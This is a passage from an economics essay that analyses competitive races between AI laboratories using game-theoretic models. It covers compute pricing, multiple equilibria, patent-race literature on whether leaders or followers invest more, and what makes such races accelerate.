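| Rest | 0 | −0.08 |
| Train | 0.20 | −0.20 |

In the linear race, investing was better whatever the rival did, but here training is better only if the rival rests. If both train, they stay level, price competition leaves them no revenue, and each has spent 0.20. The game has three equilibria: laboratory 1 trains and laboratory 2 rests, laboratory 2 trains and laboratory 1 rests, or each trains with probability 0.62. In the third, the laboratories randomize independently, so they have a 47 percent chance of ending up at different levels, and each loses 0.05 on average.

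The same is true when the laboratories can choose a step of any size. For both to choose the same investment x, the last bit of it must be worth its cost and a further bit must not be. At parity the last bit returns 0.125 per unit and the next bit returns 0.625, while each costs x per unit. So x would have to be both at most 0.125 and at least 0.625, which is impossible. The draft rules out only the case where both invest nothing, but its kink rules out every pair of equal investments. If one laboratory invests 0.63 and the other 0.12, neither gains by changing its investment, and the leader ends the period managing tasks 68 percent longer than the follower's. The model does not determine which laboratory leads.

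An earlier version of the draft reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It replaced the kink with a smooth curve and found that parity is stable if repeatable sales make up more than half of the prize. The current version withdraws that threshold because price competition doesn't produce the smooth curve. In the one-period game, repeatable sales drive two level laboratories apart. With a purely one-time prize there is no kink, and both can invest 0.25 and stay level.

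These results cover a single period. In a longer race, a laboratory that breaks a truce must also consider how its rival will respond. In the linear race, expecting a fierce response could keep both laboratories at rest, and the one-period proof does not rule that out here.

The draft also warns that solving such a game by computer can make inaction look stable when it isn't, because the program usually allows only a few levels of investment. If the smallest level above zero were 1.3, a laboratory that trained alone would get a return of 0.840 at a cost of 0.845. Both laboratories would then rest, but only because the program doesn't allow a smaller investment.

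Very large steps cause the opposite problem. The leader's revenue grows exponentially with its lead, while the computing power it needs grows with the square of the step. A step of 9 would multiply task length by about 8,000. At a fixed price of 1, it would return 45 and cost 40.5. Larger steps would be even more profitable, so the model has no best step unless computing power is limited.

### The price of computing power

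In the draft there are Q units of computing power. Training uses T of them, and the other Q − T serve households. Because better systems no longer add much to what households get, the draft fixes their total spending at W. That money has to pay for whatever computing power training leaves over, so the price of a unit is

R = W/(Q − T)

When no laboratory is training, the price is at its lowest, W/Q. A laboratory that owns its chips faces the same price, because it gives up R in rent for every unit it uses for training.

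Suppose capacity is 100 and households spend 100, so that the floor is 1:

| Computing power used for training | Left for households | Price | Laboratories' training bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| 75 | 25 | 4 | 300 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 900 |

Between the first row and the last, training rises by 80 percent and its cost rises ninefold. The extra money goes to chip owners. Households still spend 100 but get a fifth as much computing power.

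With this price in the linear race, higher stakes can raise spending much more than they speed up the frontier when chips are scarce. Let capacity and the price floor both be 1, and let each laboratory take the price as given. If a unit of lead is worth 1.6, the two laboratories together train with 54 percent of capacity and pay 1.18. Doubling the worth of a lead to 3.2 raises training to 73 percent of capacity and more than doubles spending, to 2.74, but the frontier moves only 16 percent faster. At a fixed price, the same doubling would have quadrupled spending and doubled the speed of the frontier.

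In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) had already computed how competitors in an AI race respond when computing power becomes cheaper or more expensive. In their model, competitors divide their spending between performance and safety. In *The Power Game*, the laboratories' own demand moves the price, so each laboratory's training makes its rival's more expensive.

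The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds whether or not the laboratories are in equilibrium. But it assumes that capacity is fixed, which is reasonable over a few months and a poor approximation over several years. In the example, if training uses 75 units and capacity doubles to 200, the price falls from 4 to 0.8, below the old floor.

The notes to a much longer version of the draft, *Reliability, Compute Scarcity, and Frontier AI Races*, apply the formula to dollar figures. They derive a floor of 2.95 dollars per hour for one AI chip from the announced cost of Stargate, a data-centre programme of 500 billion dollars for 10 gigawatts. In June 2026, a cloud company's list price for the kind of chip the calculation assumes was 10.50 dollars per hour. With these figures, the formula implies that training took 72 percent of capacity. Using the cheaper Abilene data centre instead lowers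 the floor to 0.74 dollars and raises the share to 93 percent.

That spread alone makes the method hard to rely on. A list price also includes the seller's profit and the cost of keeping chips available on demand, and the formula would attribute both to training. In the draft's main computed equilibrium, laboratories that are level in capability use only 17 percent of their capacity for training, and the investment levels the program allows cannot raise that share above 32 percent. The notes point out this mismatch and state that they contain no data on how much computing power any laboratory uses for training.

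### When a one-time prize makes a lead grow

When the prize is purely one-time, the return is smooth, and the method used for the linear race still works near parity. The website for an earlier version of *The Power Game* gives a formula for when a small lead grows but omits the derivation, which is short.

Near parity, the logistic return is approximately ω(p1·g − p3·g³), with p1 = a/4 and p3 = a³/48. It has no g² term, so the curvature m from the linear-quadratic race is zero. The solution used for that race has no tipping when m = 0. Here, the cubic term causes tipping through the rival's reaction.

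When the two laboratories are level, a unit of lead is worth about ωp1/(ρ + μ), and each laboratory invests that amount divided by the cost parameter c. As the gap g grows in either direction, the value of further progress falls for both laboratories by about 3ωp3·g²/(ρ + 3μ), because another unit of lead hardly changes who will solve the problem first. Both laboratories therefore invest less.

That gives the leader an advantage. If it pulls further ahead, the follower cuts back, which protects the lead. If the follower closes some of the gap, the leader trains harder, which undoes part of the gain. A unit of progress is therefore worth more to the leader than to the follower. Using S, as before, for the rate at which the worth of a lead rises with the gap, the value equation gives

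S = 6·p1·p3·ω²/[c(ρ + μ)(ρ + 2μ)(ρ + 3μ)]

The gap grows at rate 2S/c − μ, so the race tips when

12·p1·p3·ω²/[c²(ρ + μ)(ρ + 2μ)(ρ + 3μ)] > μ

This agrees with the draft's formula for a prize whose size does not grow with the frontier. Substituting for p1 and p3 gives a simpler form. The threshold stake is

ω* = (4c/a²)·√[μ(ρ + μ)(ρ + 2μ)(ρ + 3μ)]

With a = c = 1, ρ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02, the threshold stake ω* is about 0.029. At that stake, each laboratory invests 0.06 per period when the two are level, enough to double its task length about every 11 periods, so even a slow race can tip. Raising the imitation rate μ to 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.077. Doubling a, which sets how steeply value rises with task length, cuts the threshold to a quarter. Doubling c, the cost of computing power, doubles the threshold, so scarce chips make parity somewhat more stable.

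Here, the size of the prize affects whether a lead grows, because a larger prize makes the laboratories invest more at parity and cut back faster as the gap widens. The basic value of a lead had no such effect in the linear-quadratic race.

The threshold is a leading-order approximation, so it keeps only the largest terms for small stakes. One term it drops is 3S²/c, which also appears in the linear-quadratic race. At the threshold, this term is already about a fifth as large as the (ρ + 2μ)S that the approximation keeps, and including it would make tipping start at a smaller stake. So 0.029 is a rough guide and probably too high. The formula also doesn't cover large gaps, and it fails as soon as part of the prize is repeatable and the kink appears.

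### What the draft's computations found

The draft uses a computer program to solve the full game with the kink. The program restricts the gap to a list of values and the investments to a few levels. It starts from a guess at the value functions and solves a small game, like the one in the table above, at every gap. The solutions give new value functions, and the program repeats the procedure until the value functions stop changing.

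*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) recounts Fink and Takahashi's proof that games of this kind have an equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state. The players may have to randomize, and some games require it even when two players each control a single state and have just two actions. The theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find the equilibrium or establish whether a lead grows in it.

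In the benchmark run, with 21 possible gaps, 5 levels of investment and a stake of 0.25, the laboratories leave the neighbourhood of parity within ten periods with probability one. In the long run one of them is always far ahead. The notes to *Reliability, Compute Scarcity, and Frontier AI Races* also report how this result fares when the details change:

| Run | Did it converge? | Chance of leaving parity within ten periods |
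|---|---|---|
| 15 gaps, 4 investment levels | No | 0 |
| 21 gaps, 5 investment levels (benchmark) | Yes | 1 |
| 25 gaps, 5 investment levels | No | 1 |

Only the benchmark grid converged, so the results from the others are not equilibria. Such failures are common. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), which computes equilibria of pricing games, warns that the usual methods for such models need not converge and that several equilibria may exist.

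Of the 29 runs in the notes, 26 leave parity quickly and 11 failed to converge. The benchmark result holds under random disturbances to the gap. It also mostly holds when the laboratories make mistakes. If they choose at random a tenth of the time, one of them is far ahead 96 percent of the time instead of always.

The converged runs include both quick exit and lasting parity. This is limited evidence that one game has two equilibria, because the converged run that stays at parity has a smaller stake than the benchmark. Its laboratories do no training when they are level, and it uses a coarse grid. The smaller stake may really produce a calm race, or the smallest step on the grid may be too large to be worth taking, which is the artefact that the draft warns about. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

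The direction of the drift is better evidence of multiple equilibria. In the benchmark run, laboratory 2 starts level with its rival and gains 1.38 on it in one period on average, roughly a factor of four in task length. The two laboratories are identical, so if they followed the same rule, the average drift from parity would be zero. The program has therefore found an uneven equilibrium, like the one in which one laboratory trains and the other rests. With a different starting guess and the same returns and costs, laboratory 1 pulls ahead instead.

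The program also needs a rule for choosing among equilibria when a small game has several, and the draft's main runs take the one with the largest combined payoff. This rule favors leaving parity, because repeatable sales earn nothing there and the laboratories' combined return is higher when one leads. In the table of payoffs above, the combined payoff is 0.12 in each of the two uneven equilibria and −0.09 in the randomized one, so the rule would pick an uneven one and parity would end at once. The laboratories also leave parity under the four other selection rules reported in the notes, but none of those runs converged.

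The draft therefore proves that an equilibrium exists, but not that the race tips. Its computations make tipping plausible when the prize has a large repeatable part and a kink at parity. They would be more convincing if they converged on finer grids, and if the laboratories still separated under a rule that treated them alike.

### Which equilibrium?

Economists studying ordinary industries have met the same difficulty. *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) analyzes two firms that make the same product and can pay to switch to the latest, cheaper method of production. As in *The Power Game*, only the better firm earns anything, and it earns the difference between them. If both invest at once, price competition eliminates the return for both, but if neither does, one of them would gain by investing.

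When the firms decide simultaneously, there are a vast number of Markov-perfect equilibria. In one, a single firm makes all the investments and collects monopoly profits forever. In another, both firms randomize and earn nothing. In many others, the firms take turns overtaking each other. The possible pairs of payoffs fill a triangle whose corners are monopoly for one firm, monopoly for the other, and zero for both.

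Overtaking is easier in their model than in a gap game, because either firm can buy the latest technology, however far behind it is. An AI laboratory has to close the whole gap by training or imitation. Their result shows how many outcomes this form of price competition allows, but it doesn't imply that laboratories are likely to leapfrog each other.

*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) finds a similar range of outcomes, from a modest lead to complete dominance, in a model where firms get better by producing and lose some of what they have learned. The model can have several equilibria.

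One response is to rule out equilibria that seem unreasonable. Abbring, Campbell and Yang (2026) do this in *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* for two firms whose technology improves by itself and which choose only whether to stay in the market. They require that both firms follow the same rule and that a firm with better technology never leaves while a worse one stays. All the equilibria that remain imply the same course for the industry. But when firms choose how much to invest, as laboratories do, Abbring and colleagues say that little is known about the full set of equilibria beyond computed examples that have several.

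A similar requirement for laboratories could be that the leader never invests less than the follower, but this would not help at parity, where there is no leader. Requiring both laboratories to follow the same rule would help more. In the one-period game with a kink, the only equilibria that meet this requirement are those in which the laboratories randomize, and chance then decides who gets ahead.

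Timing can also determine the outcome. Iskhakov and colleagues find that the set of possible payoffs shrinks if the firms take turns, and that only one equilibrium remains if the technology is also certain to improve every period. The small game between laboratories works the same way. If laboratory 1 visibly commits to training before laboratory 2 decides, laboratory 2 does better by resting, and laboratory 1 earns its 0.20. If laboratory 2 commits first, the result is reversed. Real laboratories start their large training runs at different times, so assuming simultaneous choices may overstate how uncertain the outcome is. Taking turns has this effect only if the second laboratory can see the first one's commitment and believes it is final.

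Multiple equilibria also complicate any forecast of what cheaper chips would do. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes methods that follow an equilibrium step by step as a model's parameters change, but cautions that they may not find every equilibrium. It also reports that in a model of predatory pricing, policy changed the set of equilibria as well as behaviour within each one. A subsidy for computing power could likewise rule out an even race that had been one of several possible outcomes, and an analyst who followed only the original equilibrium might miss that change.

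## Who invests more, the leader or the follower, and does the lead grow?

Price competition and scarce computing power can give one of two equal laboratories a lead. Whether that lead then grows depends largely on which laboratory invests more, and models of patent races disagree about whether it is the leader or the follower. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions about what the racers can win and what they can see. The more common result is that the leader tries harder, which happens even in a best-of-three contest.

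### A best-of-three contest

Two laboratories play up to three rounds, and the first to win two rounds gets a prize of 1. A laboratory that puts effort x into a round against effort y wins it with probability x/(x + y). Each unit of effort costs 1, whether the laboratory wins or loses the round. Both know the score and choose their efforts simultaneously in each round. The numbers in this example are original calculations.

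A laboratory's stake in a round is the difference between what it can expect after winning the round and after losing it. With a stake of v, it chooses x to maximize

v·x/(x + y) − x

At the best x, the last bit of effort adds exactly what it costs, so v·y/(x + y)² = 1. A rival with a stake of w faces the matching condition w·x/(x + y)² = 1. Dividing one by the other gives x/y = v/w, so efforts are in the same proportion as stakes. Substituting back gives

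total effort = v·w/(v + w)

We can now work backward. If each laboratory has won a round, the third round decides who wins the prize, and both stakes are 1. Each laboratory exerts 0.25 of effort, for a total of 0.50, and has an even chance of winning, so reaching the third round is worth 0.25 to each.

Now suppose one laboratory leads by a round. If it wins the second round it gets 1, and if it loses it enters a deciding round worth 0.25 to each laboratory, so its stake is 0.75. The follower gets nothing if it loses and reaches the deciding round if it wins, so its stake is 0.25. Total effort falls to 0.19, of which the leader supplies three quarters. The leader therefore wins the second round with probability 0.75, and if it loses, it has an even chance in the third. Its overall probability of winning is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

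Net of effort, leading by one round is worth 0.672 and trailing by one is worth 0.016. The difference, 0.656, is each laboratory's stake in the first round, so their total effort in that round is 0.33.

| Position | Stakes | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.66 each | 0.33 |
| One laboratory leads by a round | leader 0.75, follower 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Level before the last round | 1 each | 0.50 |

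The follower's effort drops from 0.164 in the first round to 0.047 in the second. This discouragement effect is only partly due to the follower's worse odds. Even if the follower catches up, it has to exert 0.25 units of effort for an even chance in the deciding round, which halves the value of catching up. The leader's effort also falls slightly, from 0.164 to 0.141, because a discouraged rival is easier to beat.

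In a race with a finish line, effort depends on the distance left to run as well as the gap, so the model needs both as state variables. Here the laboratories are level both at the start and before the last round, but they try harder in the last round because the prize is closer.

The pattern doesn't depend on this rule for winning a round. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) solves a race in continuous time, where a firm's effort is its chance of completing a stage per unit of time and costs half its square. With a prize of 1 and two stages to complete, each firm starts with an effort of 0.36. Once one completes a stage, it invests 0.38 and the other 0.25, and if the follower draws level, both invest 0.67. The leader wins about 80 percent of the time. The follower cuts its effort less than in the best-of-three contest, and the leader raises its effort slightly instead of reducing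 it.

Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same ordering in their own two-stage patent race. The leader does more research than the follower, and both do more if the follower catches up. The finishing line partly explains the leader's greater effort, because completing the last stage wins the whole prize, while completing the first only improves the chance of winning it. A firm therefore has more reason to work hard as it gets closer to the end, whatever its rival does.

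### How a small lead can end a race

In these contests the follower keeps making at least a little effort, but in the first of three models in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, it gives up immediately. Two firms can do research at a fixed cost per unit of time. The longer a firm has been doing research, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any moment. Each firm immediately sees what the other is doing, and a firm that stops cannot return. The project would be profitable for one firm alone, but both would lose money if they both continued until the discovery.

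Under these conditions, a firm that starts first, even by a little, faces no competition. If both firms kept investing, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make finishing the race worthwhile even against an active rival. From then on the leader would never quit and the follower could expect only losses, so the follower would have to quit by that point. The follower never starts because it knows it would pay for research without being able to drive out the leader.

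Economists call it *preemption* when the follower drops out because it cannot overtake the leader in experience. This happens even though discovery is random and the follower's chance of making it first might be almost as good as the leader's.

The result also depends on the firms being unable to commit in advance. If the follower could commit to carrying on regardless, the leader might quit instead.

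The other two models allow *leapfrogging*, in which the follower overtakes the leader. In one, research has two stages, and completing the first improves a firm's prospects so much that a rival with more experience may drop out. A follower that is only slightly behind may therefore keep going, hoping to complete the first stage before the leader.

In the other model, the firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can take no steps, one step at a low cost, or two steps at more than twice that cost. If both reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are tied, the winner is chosen by coin toss.

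Let the prize be 10, one step cost 1 and two steps cost 3, and suppose the leader needs one more step. Solving the model with these numbers gives:

| Follower is behind by | Leader | Follower | Expected total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | takes two steps | takes two steps | 6 |
| 1 step | takes one step (60%) or two (40%) | quits (60%) or takes two steps (40%) | 3 |
| 2 steps or more | takes one step | quits | 1 |

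When the follower is one step behind, both firms have to randomize. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and force a tie. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have paid for a second step it didn't need. Suppose the leader takes one step 60 percent of the time. Taking two steps then costs the follower 3 and wins it half the prize with probability 0.6, for an expected gain of 3. The follower is therefore indifferent between taking two steps and quitting, and its expected profit is zero even though it wins 12 percent of the time.

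A follower two steps behind quits, however large the prize, because even a surprise sprint would not close the gap. The shorter the delay, the closer a follower must be to keep competing. As the delay approaches zero, firms compete only while they are tied.

Better monitoring could therefore cut total spending by leading a follower to quit, rather than by getting both laboratories to spend less while they stay in the race. But this holds only if the market is too small for two. A laboratory that can sell a second-best system to some customers would lose that income by quitting, so I expect fewer exits among AI laboratories than this model implies, unless price competition leaves the follower with nothing.

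Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, also leave out luck and hidden moves, but they let each player choose how far to advance. The players take turns, and each sees the other's position before deciding. The state consists of both players' distances from the finishing line. Often the winner behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If neither player starts far enough ahead to make the other give up, the one that moves first jumps that far ahead. The other then gives up, and competition has no further effect on the winner.

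Whether a player can make its rival give up depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how cheaply it can advance. A player further from the finish can still make its rival give up if it values the prize much more, because the rival expects it to outdo any effort the rival would find worth making. So an observer who knows only the gap between two laboratories may not be able to tell which has the strategic advantage.

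### Effort when the gap is the only state

In 1987 Harris and Vickers combined luck with the chance to respond as the race unfolds. In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. Vickers's thesis contains a version he could solve by hand, which he calls a tug-of-war. The first firm to get a given number of stages ahead wins the prize, so the gap is the only state variable. Each firm always knows the gap, effort costs half its square, and neither firm discounts the future.

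His solution is compact. A firm that is n stages ahead chooses

x(n) = x(0)·2^(−n(n−1)/2)

with n negative if the firm is behind. If the prize is 1 and a firm needs a lead of three stages, the formula gives the efforts below. The last column follows from the chances of completing each next stage.

| Gap | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader completes the next stage first | Leader wins overall |
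|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 67% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 80% | 96% |

When one firm gets a stage ahead, the follower halves its effort and the leader maintains its own. At two stages the leader also slows down, because it is now less likely to lose. Total effort falls from 0.64 when the firms are level to 0.48 at a one-stage gap and 0.20 at two. In a race between laboratories, the frontier would advance more slowly on average as the lead grew.

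Total effort peaks at parity because the laboratories are competing for a single prize. Completing a stage at parity changes the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while a leader already two stages ahead can add only 4. In the gap game, where laboratories earn something in every period, an extra unit of effort is not necessarily worth most at parity.

### Why the gap tends to widen

Budd and colleagues looked for a more general rule and found that several effects operate in a random race between two firms, but that the gap tends to move in the direction in which the firms' joint payoff is greater. The gap game from earlier sections gives a simple derivation of this tendency.

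In that game the leader invests V′(g)/c and the follower V′(−g)/c, where V is the value function. Write W(g) = V(g) + V(−g) for what the two positions are worth together. The slope of W is V′(g) − V′(−g), and therefore

x1 − x2 = W′(g)/c

In any smooth equilibrium where the two laboratories follow mirror-image rules and both invest, the leader invests more than the follower exactly where their joint value W rises with the gap. This doesn't require the laboratories to care about their joint value. The leader's effort pushes towards a wider gap and the follower's towards parity. Where a wider gap raises W, the leader gains more from it than the follower loses, so the leader has the stronger incentive to invest. Where a wider gap lowers W, the follower has the stronger incentive.

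The best-of-three contest works the same way. If the leader wins the second round, the contest ends and the two sides' combined payoff is the full prize of 1. If the follower wins, the two sides together spend half the prize on the deciding round. The leader's stake in the second round is therefore 1/2 larger than the follower's.

Joint value consists of what the laboratories earn and what they spend on training. Earnings produce the *joint-profit effect*, which favors the leader if joint earnings rise with the gap. In the linear-quadratic race, joint earnings were m·g², and the curvature threshold was the point at which this effect outweighed imitation.

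A model that assumes price competition has the joint-profit effect built in. In *The Power Game*, the follower earns nothing from repeatable sales, so the leader's earnings from them are also the joint earnings. With a = 1, these earnings rise from 0.29 per unit of repeatable value when the two systems manage 8 and 6 hours to 1.02 when they manage 8 and 3. So when a model with this kind of return finds that leads grow, the finding follows partly from the assumption about how laboratories sell their services.

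Vickers's formulas show how much the form of competition can matter. Suppose customers would buy 10 units of a product at a price equal to the leader's unit cost, and one unit fewer for each increase of 1 in the price. The follower's unit cost is 1 higher than the leader's. Both want a patent on a process that would lower unit cost to 1 below the leader's current level.

| Form of competition | Worth of the patent to the leader | Worth of the patent to the follower | Joint profit if the leader wins | Joint profit if the follower wins |
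|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms set prices | 18 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Firms set quantities | 9.8 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 25 |

When firms set prices, the cheaper producer takes all the sales, and the leader is much keener to win the patent. When they set quantities, competition is milder, both stay in business, and the follower is slightly keener, though not always. For example, if the follower's costs are 2 higher than the leader's and the new process is 2 cheaper than the leader's, the patent is worth 21.3 to the leader and 20 to the follower. Vickers also finds that, over a sequence of patents, intense competition for customers can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can let the firms take turns in the lead.

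Joint costs, the other part of joint value, can widen the gap even when joint earnings never change. In the best-of-three contest and the tug-of-war, the total prize is the same whoever wins, but two firms spend less competing for it when they are far apart. This saving is a *joint-cost effect*. It also explains why a purely one-time prize could make a lead grow in the race for computing power, even though one laboratory's gain there was always the other's loss. Both laboratories trained less as they moved apart, which lowered their combined costs.

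Investment also depends on what happens when the gap reaches its maximum. Suppose freely available models prevent a follower from falling more than some fixed distance behind. A leader at that distance cannot widen its lead, so it has little reason to train until the follower starts to catch up. In the tug-of-war, by contrast, the leader wins the prize when the gap reaches its maximum, and a follower close to that point has almost nothing to gain by investing.

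### Followers who fight back

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reaches the opposite conclusion about who works harder. In the stage races of Vickers and of Grossman and Shapiro, past work helped only by completing a stage. In Doraszelski's race it adds directly to the chance of success, as experience did in the first preemption model, but here the firms also choose how hard to work. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment is

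λu + γz^ψ

where u is current effort and z is the knowledge it has accumulated. The parameters λ and γ set how much each contributes, and ψ determines whether knowledge has increasing returns. Knowledge may also fade with time. Each firm sees both stocks of knowledge, which together form the state, and the first to make the discovery wins the larger prize.

Doraszelski solved the model by computer for 1,458 combinations of parameters, excluding a few because of numerical problems. When ψ is 1, so that every unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the chance of success, the follower always outspends the leader. The leader can spend less because its past work already gives it a good chance of success, while the follower has to make up for having less knowledge. For a given total of knowledge, the firms' combined spending is lowest when they are level, which is the opposite of the result in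 the tug-of-war model.

A follower that invests more than the leader can still be less likely to win. In one example, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that both firms would hold in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout, and the gap narrows. The follower wins 14 percent of the time if the discovery comes almost at once, and its chance over the whole race is 28 percent.

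With increasing returns to knowledge, the results are less clear. When ψ is 2, the follower outspends the leader at every position in only 13 percent of cases. The gap still shrinks from every position in 68 percent of cases, partly because the leader's larger stock of knowledge loses more as knowledge fades. Spending is highest when the two are level in 74 percent of cases.

I give these results less weight for AI laboratories than for firms such as drug companies. In Doraszelski's formula, a firm with enough knowledge will make the discovery without further effort. But an AI laboratory must still train a new model to get a better one, even though know-how from earlier models makes the training more productive. Doraszelski points out that if knowledge helped only in combination with current effort, the leader might have more reason to invest, which would shift the result back towards growing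 leads.

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, models two firms that innovate repeatedly. The state is how many more innovations one has introduced than the other, and it changes at random, with odds that depend on both firms' efforts. Contrary to the usual view, he finds that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is sufficiently ahead, to secure a durable lead, and also when it is behind, to regain the lead.

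A finishing line would remove the leader's motive to defend its position, because a firm that has won has no lead left to protect. In a perpetual race, a firm one innovation ahead can lose its lead through a single piece of bad luck, while a firm several ahead can survive a run of failures. Of the classic models, Hörner's is closest to the gap game, because its state is a gap and no firm ever wins for good. It therefore gives us strong reason to doubt that two laboratories must invest most when they are level.

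In *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009), players compete in a series of rounds for an overall prize, and each round can also carry its own prize. The score is public, and the player who makes the greater effort wins the round for certain.

Without round prizes, that rule would make the follower in a best-of-three contest give up after losing the first round. Two level players in the deciding round would together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth, so the follower would expect to gain nothing by reaching it.

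Now suppose winning any round brings an extra 0.2. Winning the second round is then worth 0.2 to the follower and 1.2 to the leader, and the standard solution for such contests gives the follower a 1 in 12 chance of winning it. Konrad and Kovenock show that when each round carries its own prize, even a large lead doesn't discourage the follower completely, and every possible score occurs with some probability.

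The same prize has a larger effect under the gentler rule of the original example, where the chance of winning is proportional to effort. With an extra prize of 0.2 for each round, a follower that is one round behind raises its effort from 0.047 to 0.115, and the leader's overall chance of winning falls from 0.875 to 0.82. For a laboratory, a round might be one generation of models, and the extra prize might be the contracts that the best model of that generation brings. The prize helps the follower only if it can win a round while it is behind overall, so it doesn't help a laboratory that has to close the whole gap before it can sell anything.

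| Result | Assumption that produces it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Effort peaks at parity | A single prize goes to whoever gets far enough ahead | Vickers |
| Effort peaks at parity, and a distant follower quits | Rivals see each other's progress after a delay | *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* |
| Any lead ends the race | Rivals see each other at once, the follower cannot overtake, and only one firm can make a profit | *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* |
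| The lead tends to grow | The joint payoff rises with the gap, because the pair earn more or spend less | Budd and colleagues |
| The follower outspends the leader | Past research adds directly to the chance of success, without increasing returns, and firms can vary their effort | Doraszelski |
| The follower can retake the lead | Competition for customers is mild enough for both to earn money | Vickers |
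| The follower keeps trying | Each round has a prize of its own | Konrad and Kovenock |
| Effort can be high far from parity | The race never ends, so a leader can invest to make its lead durable | Hörner |

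## What makes a race accelerate?

In most of the models so far, a laboratory's investment depends on how far ahead or behind it is. That limits how long a race can accelerate. If two laboratories stay level and the stakes and costs are fixed, they invest the same amount in every period. In the linear race, task length therefore doubles no faster in the hundredth period than in the first.

A growing lead can make the leader train harder, but the effect may be slow. In the linear-quadratic race with m at 0.0033, a leader that starts with a gap of 0.29 takes about 400 periods to double its investment. For both laboratories to train harder each period, something has to change with time or with the frontier, such as the value of a lead, the cost of training, or the progress that training brings.

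### Growing stakes and falling costs

Suppose that k, the earnings from a unit of lead in the linear race, grows at rate n because AI takes over more of the economy's work. The results below are original calculations that extend that race. The worth of a unit of lead now has to satisfy ρA = k − μA + nA, and each laboratory invests

x = k·e^(nt)/(c(ρ + μ − n))

where k is the value at the start. With the usual numbers and n = 0.05, investment starts at 0.6 instead of 0.4 and grows by 5 percent per period. The jump at the start comes entirely from expectations. No stakes have grown yet, but a lead gained today will still partly exist when leads are worth more. An overly optimistic revenue forecast can therefore speed up a race even if the revenue never arrives.

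Falling costs raise investment gradually, without such a jump. If the cost parameter c falls by 5 percent per period, a unit of lead is still worth 0.4, so investment starts at 0.4 and then grows by 5 percent per period. The laboratories don't wait for training to get cheaper, because how much they train today doesn't affect their later training costs.

| What changes each period | Investment at the start | Growth of investment | Spending at the start | Growth of spending |
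|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Stakes grow 4% | 0.55 | 4% | 0.149 | 8% |
| Stakes grow 5% | 0.60 | 5% | 0.180 | 10% |
| Costs fall 5% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.080 | 5% |

Spending grows twice as fast as the stakes, because the cost of training rises with the square of investment. If the stakes grow at 5 percent, the training bill rises exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it, so its discounted total is infinite. At 4 percent, the total is 7.4 for each laboratory, compared with 0.8 when the stakes are fixed. If a laboratory at parity earns 0.2 at the start and its income grows with the stakes, training costs more than its entire income after about seven periods. The laboratories then need investors or cheaper training to keep going.

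The stakes may also grow because the frontier advances. In *The Power Game*, a system's value to producers is proportional to e^(aq), so the stakes grow faster when progress is faster. If the laboratories treat each period's stakes as permanent, investment x follows dx/dt = a·x². With a = 0.1 and a starting investment of 0.4, investment grows by 4 percent per period at first, doubles after 12.5 periods and becomes infinite after 25.

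A limited supply of chips would prevent that. In the earlier example, where the laboratories compete for a fixed capacity of 1, raising the value of a unit of lead from 1.6 to 32 increases the training bill 27-fold but raises the frontier's speed by only a third, from 0.74 to 0.98 per period, and the speed can never exceed 1. However large the stakes, sustained acceleration requires more chips or more progress from each chip.

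### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI can help a laboratory develop the next system. *The Power Game* includes this effect in its approximation near parity. A laboratory with a lead of g gets e^(βg/2) times as much progress from the same training as it would at parity, and its rival gets e^(−βg/2) times as much, where β measures how strongly a lead helps research. With β = 0.2 and laboratories at 8 and 6 hours, the leader's training is 6 percent more productive than the follower's.

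The leader also trains more, because training brings it more progress. The two effects together add a term to the condition for a small lead to grow when the prize is purely one-time:

2β·p1·ω/(c(ρ + μ)) + 12·p1·p3·ω²/(c²(ρ + μ)(ρ + 2μ)(ρ + 3μ)) > μ

The second term was already there, and arises because the laboratories cut back as the gap between them widens. With a = c = 1, ρ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02, a β of 0.2 lowers the threshold stake from about 0.029 to 0.016. At that threshold, the research term provides about two thirds of what is needed to overcome imitation. The formula omits terms in β², but including them still gives a threshold of 0.016.

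A prize that grows with the frontier also helps leads grow. According to the draft, near parity it acts like raising β by a/2. The leader expects a larger share of the prize, so it gains more when the prize grows and has an extra reason to push the frontier. With a = 1 and β = 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.007, though the approximation is less accurate at these values.

Suppose that new research tools, instead of helping only the leader, double the progress that both laboratories get from a unit of training. The reward for training doubles too, so at a fixed price of computing power both train twice as much, and the frontier moves four times as fast. Two level laboratories stay level, but the tools have the same effect as cutting c to a quarter. The threshold stake is proportional to c, so it falls from 0.016 to 0.004, which can make an accidental lead more likely to grow even though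 the tools favour neither laboratory.

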